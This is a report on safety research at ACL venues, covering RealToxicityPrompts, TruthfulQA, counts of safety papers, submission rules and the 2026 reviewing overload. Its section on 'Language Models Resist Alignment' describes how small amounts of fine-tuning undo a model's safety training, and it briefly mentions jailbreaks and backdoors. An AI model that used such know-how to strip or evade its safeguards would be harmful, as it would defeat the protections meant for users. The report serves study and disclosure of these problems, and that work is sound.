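Preprints can weaken anonymous review. A preprint is a version of a paper that authors post online before a journal or conference has accepted it, usually with their names on it, so a reviewer may already have seen who wrote it. The ACL therefore introduced an anonymity period, from about a month before the submission deadline until the decision, when authors could not post or update a named preprint of a paper under review. For EMNLP in 2020, the period began on 1 May and decisions came on 14 September, according to EMNLP (2020), so authors who had not posted by the end of April had to wait four and a half months.

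The rule's supporters wanted to protect unknown authors. A reviewer who recognises a famous professor or a large company may trust a paper more, and a student at a little-known university gets no such benefit. Opponents objected that several months was a long time in such a fast-moving field. Others might publish the same idea first, or the model tested might be out of date before anyone could read the paper.

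The protection was also incomplete, because authors could post a named preprint before the period started. The BERT preprint appeared in October 2018, eight months before the conference, and by the time it was held many people in the field knew who had written the paper. Well-organised groups could plan to post early, but authors who finished close to the deadline had to wait.

The society ended the anonymity period on 15 February 2024. Reviewing is still anonymous, but authors may now post and discuss preprints under their own names at any time. Those who don't post one get some advantages, including eligibility for special awards and priority when a decision is close. Authors can make a binding promise not to post one before the meta-reviews come out, and ACL Rolling Review will desk reject the paper if they break it.

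### RealToxicityPrompts

The first volume of Findings included *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), one of the best-known early safety tests of language models. It measures how often models produce racist, sexist or otherwise abusive text. The preprint came out in September 2020, the month EMNLP's anonymity period ended.

The group took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, in equal numbers from four levels of toxicity. They cut each sentence in half and gave the first half as a prompt to a model, which continued it 25 times. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, estimated the probability that a reader would find each continuation toxic. At least one of GPT-3's 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more for 87 percent of the toxic prompts, but also for 50 percent of the harmless ones. The other four models had similar results.

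The researchers then tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking a list of offensive words hardly helped, reducing the rate for harmless prompts from 48 to 43 percent. Further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23 percent. A method that steered the model while it wrote reduced it to 17 percent, but took 14 seconds for each continuation instead of 0.2. Because it was so slow, the researchers sampled only ten continuations for each prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce toxic text.

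The scores depend on the classifier's accuracy, and Gehman and colleagues warned that such tools overestimate toxicity in African American English and in text that mentions minorities, such as "I'm a gay man". When they checked 100 texts generated by GPT-2, their judgements matched the classifier's output 80 percent of the time.

Other developers soon adopted the test. Google's researchers used it in *GLaM* (2021) and found that their model's toxicity closely followed that of the prompt. They added that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be too many for a real product. The test is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of safety, because it was designed for models that continue a text and does not cover how a chatbot responds to a harmful request.

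### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat common human mistakes. It appeared as a preprint in September 2021 and was published at the 2022 ACL meeting, one of the first two conferences to use ARR.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The researchers produced the first 437 by testing questions on GPT-3 and dropping any that it consistently got right. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. They judged the answers themselves and counted a reply such as "No comment" as truthful, because it asserts nothing false.

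The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21 percent for the model and 87 percent for the person. Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions, since more than half were those left after a filter removed questions GPT-3 answered correctly. The human figures come from one participant, who answered 250 questions.

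Larger models generally did worse, which was the most surprising result. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues explained that larger models are better at imitating their training text, including its superstitions. They did not expect more imitation to solve the problem and thought developers would do better to fine-tune models for other goals. Hilton, a co-author who worked at OpenAI, helped publish this unflattering result about his employer's model.

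Developers turned to such fine-tuning, and newer models were scoring higher on TruthfulQA before the 2022 meeting. The test is still well known, but a high score is now weak evidence that a model is truthful, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and recent models have probably been trained on them. The finding that larger models were less truthful came from models that mostly imitated text, so it does not show that today's larger chatbots are less truthful than smaller ones.

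## Safety research and the limit on submissions, 2023–2026

### Counts of safety papers

RealToxicityPrompts and TruthfulQA are well known, but two papers are poor evidence of how common safety research is at ACL venues. Two groups have since surveyed large numbers of papers, using different criteria for which ones to count.

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. They searched for the words "safe" and "safety" and discarded the 28 percent of results that were about something else. Bosten and Kleinberg's totals for the same five years come to about 29,100 papers, so safety papers were roughly 1 percent of the output, though the two studies covered slightly different venues. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper on toxic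 or false answers that never used either word.

The group was mainly interested in languages. Most of the research dealt with English, and the gap between English and other languages had grown over the period. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticises the group's review and several others for lacking a formal method, with stated research questions and rules about which papers to include. That criticism is also fair for the count, since the total depends so much on how safety is defined.

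In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted a broader group of papers, those on the limitations of large language models, whether or not these are dangerous. They collected 18,578 papers published from 2022 to 2024, leaving out workshops. They labelled the set "ACL", but about a quarter of it came from ICLR, a machine learning conference outside the society. They narrowed the set with a keyword search, then used a language model to rate how much each remaining abstract discussed limitations. The model's ratings agreed with people's ratings about as well as people's ratings agreed with each other.

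By this measure, 2,387 papers, or 13 percent, discussed a limitation in some depth. The largest group covered failures of reasoning. Papers on security risks, such as hidden backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), made up less than 10 percent of the 13 percent in most quarters. That suggests fewer than about 240 papers on security risks in three years, even with ICLR included.

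Kostikova and colleagues ran the same analysis on about 227,000 preprints and found a separate group of papers on the difficulty of aligning models with human values, which they did not find in the ACL set. By early 2025 this group had grown to around 18 percent of the limitation papers among the preprints. The share of security papers also rose among the preprints, while the apparent rise in the ACL set could have been due to chance. The comparison is rough because the preprints also covered computer vision and general machine learning. Still, by late 2024 more than three-quarters of the papers in the ACL set were about large language models, and only a small part of that work was about making them safe.

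### *Language Models Resist Alignment*

One safety paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), won a best-paper award, the society's highest recognition, at the 2025 ACL meeting in Vienna. Alignment here means training a model to behave as people intend, for example by refusing harmful requests. Other researchers had already found that a little further fine-tuning could undo alignment, sometimes even when the new data was harmless, and the group, at Peking University, wanted to know why.

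Their theory starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it well, since predictable text takes less space to store. They treated training as the compression of several datasets at once by a model of limited size. Developers pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text and align it with far less. Ji and colleagues derived a rule for what happens when someone then trains the model on a small amount of new data:

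F ∝ |Dᵢ| × Δᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of one of the earlier datasets, Δᵢ is how far the model drifts from that dataset, and F is the pull of the new training, which is the same for every dataset. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times the size of the alignment data, the model drifts about 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining text. The group named this effect elasticity and compared it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more.

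To test it, they fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, including TruthfulQA, and saved three snapshots of each model during training. They then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers was easier, as measured by training error, in all 27 comparisons. Some of the differences were very small, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, so their consistent direction is better evidence than their size.

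In another experiment they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Part of this may simply be because a model that starts with a higher safety score has further to fall.

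The proof assumes that the data follows a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues considered the main weakness of the theory. They could not afford to test the effect through a full cycle of pretraining and alignment. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current models. "Resist" in the title describes how the numbers change in training, not anything the model wants. The practical danger is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The group warned that if methods for reversing alignment improve, removing the safeguards from such models will become very cheap.

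### Where authors send safety papers

The call for papers for ACL's 2026 meeting in San Diego (*Main Conference*) listed "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" among its topics. The label does not appear in the 2027 call (*Main Conference Papers*) or in the current list of areas at ACL Rolling Review (ARR).

This change may mean little, because the organisers reworked the whole list and also removed other labels, including those for financial applications and for language models that look up documents. Safety papers still fit in several areas. ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024) lists red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), security and privacy under language modelling, adversarial attacks under interpretability, and policy and governance under ethics, bias and fairness. That list dates from April 2024, but all three areas still exist.

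The wording of the 2027 call may matter more to some authors. It asks for papers that contribute to the "computational processing of natural language"; the 2026 call had no such phrase. A study of how a chatbot misleads its users should easily meet this requirement, but a paper on how an AI agent behaves when it has access to a company's computers might need to explain how it fits. The lack of a single label also makes it harder to count safety submissions from year to year.

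### Rules for papers about harm

Authors who submit to ACL Rolling Review (ARR) must follow the ACL's code of ethics, and some of ARR's general rules matter especially for safety research. The limitations section has been compulsory since December 2023. Authors must also state on the responsible-research checklist whether they have discussed the risks of their work. ARR advises them to consider the harm a system could do when it works correctly, when it gives wrong results and when someone deliberately misuses it. It suggests that authors who publish an attack might also provide a defence or restrict access to their model. Authors may answer "no" on the checklist if they explain why, and reviewers are told not to penalise honesty about limitations.

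*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, in the version by Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024), allows authors to include harmful material such as hate speech only if it is legal in the United States, relevant to the research and helpful to the explanation. Authors must also follow published guidance on handling the material and warn readers in time for them to avoid it. A paper on toxic output can therefore print examples under these conditions.

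In 2025 the society added a rule on coordinated disclosure, which means telling a system's makers about a weakness before telling the public. The *Author Guidelines* for IJCNLP-AACL SRW 2025, a student workshop at the Asia-Pacific chapter's conference, summarise the rule. Authors who have found a way to make a model behave harmfully must contact its developers before submitting the paper, and wait at least 30 days after that first contact before making the weakness public, including in a preprint. In the paper they must report whom they contacted, how and when, and what replies they got.

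The rule covers only deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks. A study like RealToxicityPrompts, in which harmless prompts led to abusive text, would probably be exempt because it concerns faults that appear in normal use. Thirty days may be enough for a company to block one attack on a chatbot it runs, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot repair the copies that other people already have.

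Ethics reviewers must now tie each problem they find to the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, according to Bender (2024), who co-chaired ethics review for NAACL in 2021. The chairs can accept a paper conditionally, and the ethics committee then checks the final version.

The society keeps figures on these reviews in ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* to help future chairs plan their work:

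| | NAACL 2021 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers flagged | 156 | 262 |
| Papers given an ethics review | 113 | 154 |
| Accepted on conditions | 15 | 36 |
| Rejected on ethical grounds | 4 | 10 |

Conditions and rejections each made up a larger share of the reviewed papers in 2025, but practice varies so much between conferences that this is weak evidence of stricter standards. At the 2024 ACL meeting, for example, reviewers flagged 391 papers and only 56 got an ethics review. Many ethical problems concern matters such as privacy or the treatment of people who label data, so the figures are also not a count of dangerous research. Of the 154 papers in 2025, 24 had no real problem and 68 had minor ones. Ethics review rarely stops a paper at either conference, but it takes a lot of people. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a target of at least 150 active ethics reviewers for the 2025 meeting.

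### Too many submissions

Ordinary reviewing was under much greater strain. In June 2026 the editors of ARR published ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) to explain why they had suddenly given authors more papers to review. Its figures show what had happened since January:

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
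| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Reviews per reviewer, at three per paper | 3.7 | 4.8 | +32% |
| Papers per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

The last two rows are averages that assume every paper gets a full review. The workload grew most for area chairs because their number hardly changed.

The editors lowered the qualifications for reviewers and made authors with several submissions review more. They admitted that this might make the reviews worse, apologised for the short notice, and let authors who could not take on the extra work withdraw their papers without the usual penalty. Many authors were angry because they had asked for a light reviewing load on a form, then learned that the form applied only to volunteers.

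In June the editors described the large number of submissions as a "luxury problem" of too many papers written in good faith. By September the society's peer review committee was more critical, writing in ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) that 38 percent of the May submissions, or about 6,500, came from authors with no available publication record, and that some submissions were outright spam. Both descriptions can be true, because a student submitting a first paper also has no publication record.

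### The October 2026 limit

The society's executive approved its first limit on submissions, which took effect with the ARR deadline of 12 October 2026. ARR now reviews only as many papers as its reviewers can handle.

To be sure of a review, a paper must come with a service contributor, a qualified person who agrees to work as a reviewer or chair in that cycle. The contributor is usually an author, but the authors may nominate someone else. The contributor must know the paper and vouch that it is ready for a leading conference. Each contributor can support at most two papers, and in return may have to write up to ten reviews. Contributors who cannot do the work must find a replacement, or ARR will reject every paper they support or co-wrote.

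Papers without a contributor enter a lottery for any leftover reviewing capacity, and ARR desk-rejects those that are not drawn. If authors submit 1,000 papers with contributors, and the contributors write five reviews for each paper they support, they produce 5,000 reviews. The 1,000 papers need three reviews each, which leaves 2,000 reviews, enough for about 660 papers from the lottery. The real number will be lower because some contributors serve as chairs and some reviews never arrive.

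An individual also may not submit more than 20 papers in a cycle, or more than five as first or joint first author. These caps are high enough that they will affect few people, but the requirement for a qualified contributor affects everyone. It is hardest on newcomers, who are the least likely to be qualified or to know someone who is.

Some people asked whether each new author could be allowed one submission. ACL Rolling Review rejected the idea because, by its figures, most of the authors behind the 38 percent had submitted only one paper each, so allowing everyone one paper would have brought back nearly all of the overload. It pointed out that the lottery still gives newcomers a chance, and that more volunteers would mean more places. The committee had already widened the qualifications in August. It also proposed a way for people with equivalent experience to apply, and a scheme to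 match newcomers with mentors.

The arithmetic supports the reply, but random selection is a poor way to choose papers when some are spam and others are good work by beginners. Safety research may lose more than most subjects, because some of it comes from independent researchers and small organisations that have never published at an ACL venue. Such an author could still find an outside contributor, but would have to ask a near stranger to write several reviews. No results from the October cycle are available yet to show how often this happens.

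### Other places to publish

Authors who lose the lottery can submit elsewhere, and safety papers have good alternatives. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared citation counts for 60,406 long papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024. The median paper at the ACL meeting had 32 citations, compared with 26 at NAACL and 20 at EMNLP. Fewer than 1 percent of the ACL meeting's papers had no citations, the lowest share of the seven conferences. Ma, Yao and colleagues concluded that the meeting was still the leading conference in its own field.

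Language-model papers at ICLR and NeurIPS received more citations on average than those at the ACL meeting. ICLR papers averaged 230 citations, with a median of 35, while NeurIPS papers averaged 127 and ACL papers 98. Ma and colleagues left out short papers, workshops and Findings, which makes the ACL venues look better because it excludes most of their less selective output. They also did not separate safety from other subjects. A safety researcher who wants citations would have some reason to prefer ICLR, though a few heavily cited papers account for much of its high average.

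The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), which began in 2024 and is independent of the ACL, is a closer rival in subject. It covers language models, which now take up most of the ACL's own programme. In 2025 it hosted SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling, whose *Submission Guide* invited work on safety, security, privacy and bias. COLM is too new to be included in Ma and colleagues' ten-year comparison.

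Much safety research never goes through a conference. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI ethics with research on AI safety. Its ethics papers come from the proceedings of two established conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier collection and added 1,397 by searching the output of 35 laboratories and other organisations, along with some individual researchers. They noted that the newest safety work often appears first as preprints and blog posts.

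Speed is one reason laboratories publish reports on their own websites. Authors aiming for the 2026 ACL meeting had to submit by 5 January, got a decision on 4 April and presented their papers in July. A laboratory can post a report as soon as it is finished, and can write about models that nobody outside the laboratory has used, but outside reviewers may never check the work. The delay matters less than it used to for most ACL authors, because they can post a preprint first, though those who have found a new way to attack a model must still wait the 30 days.
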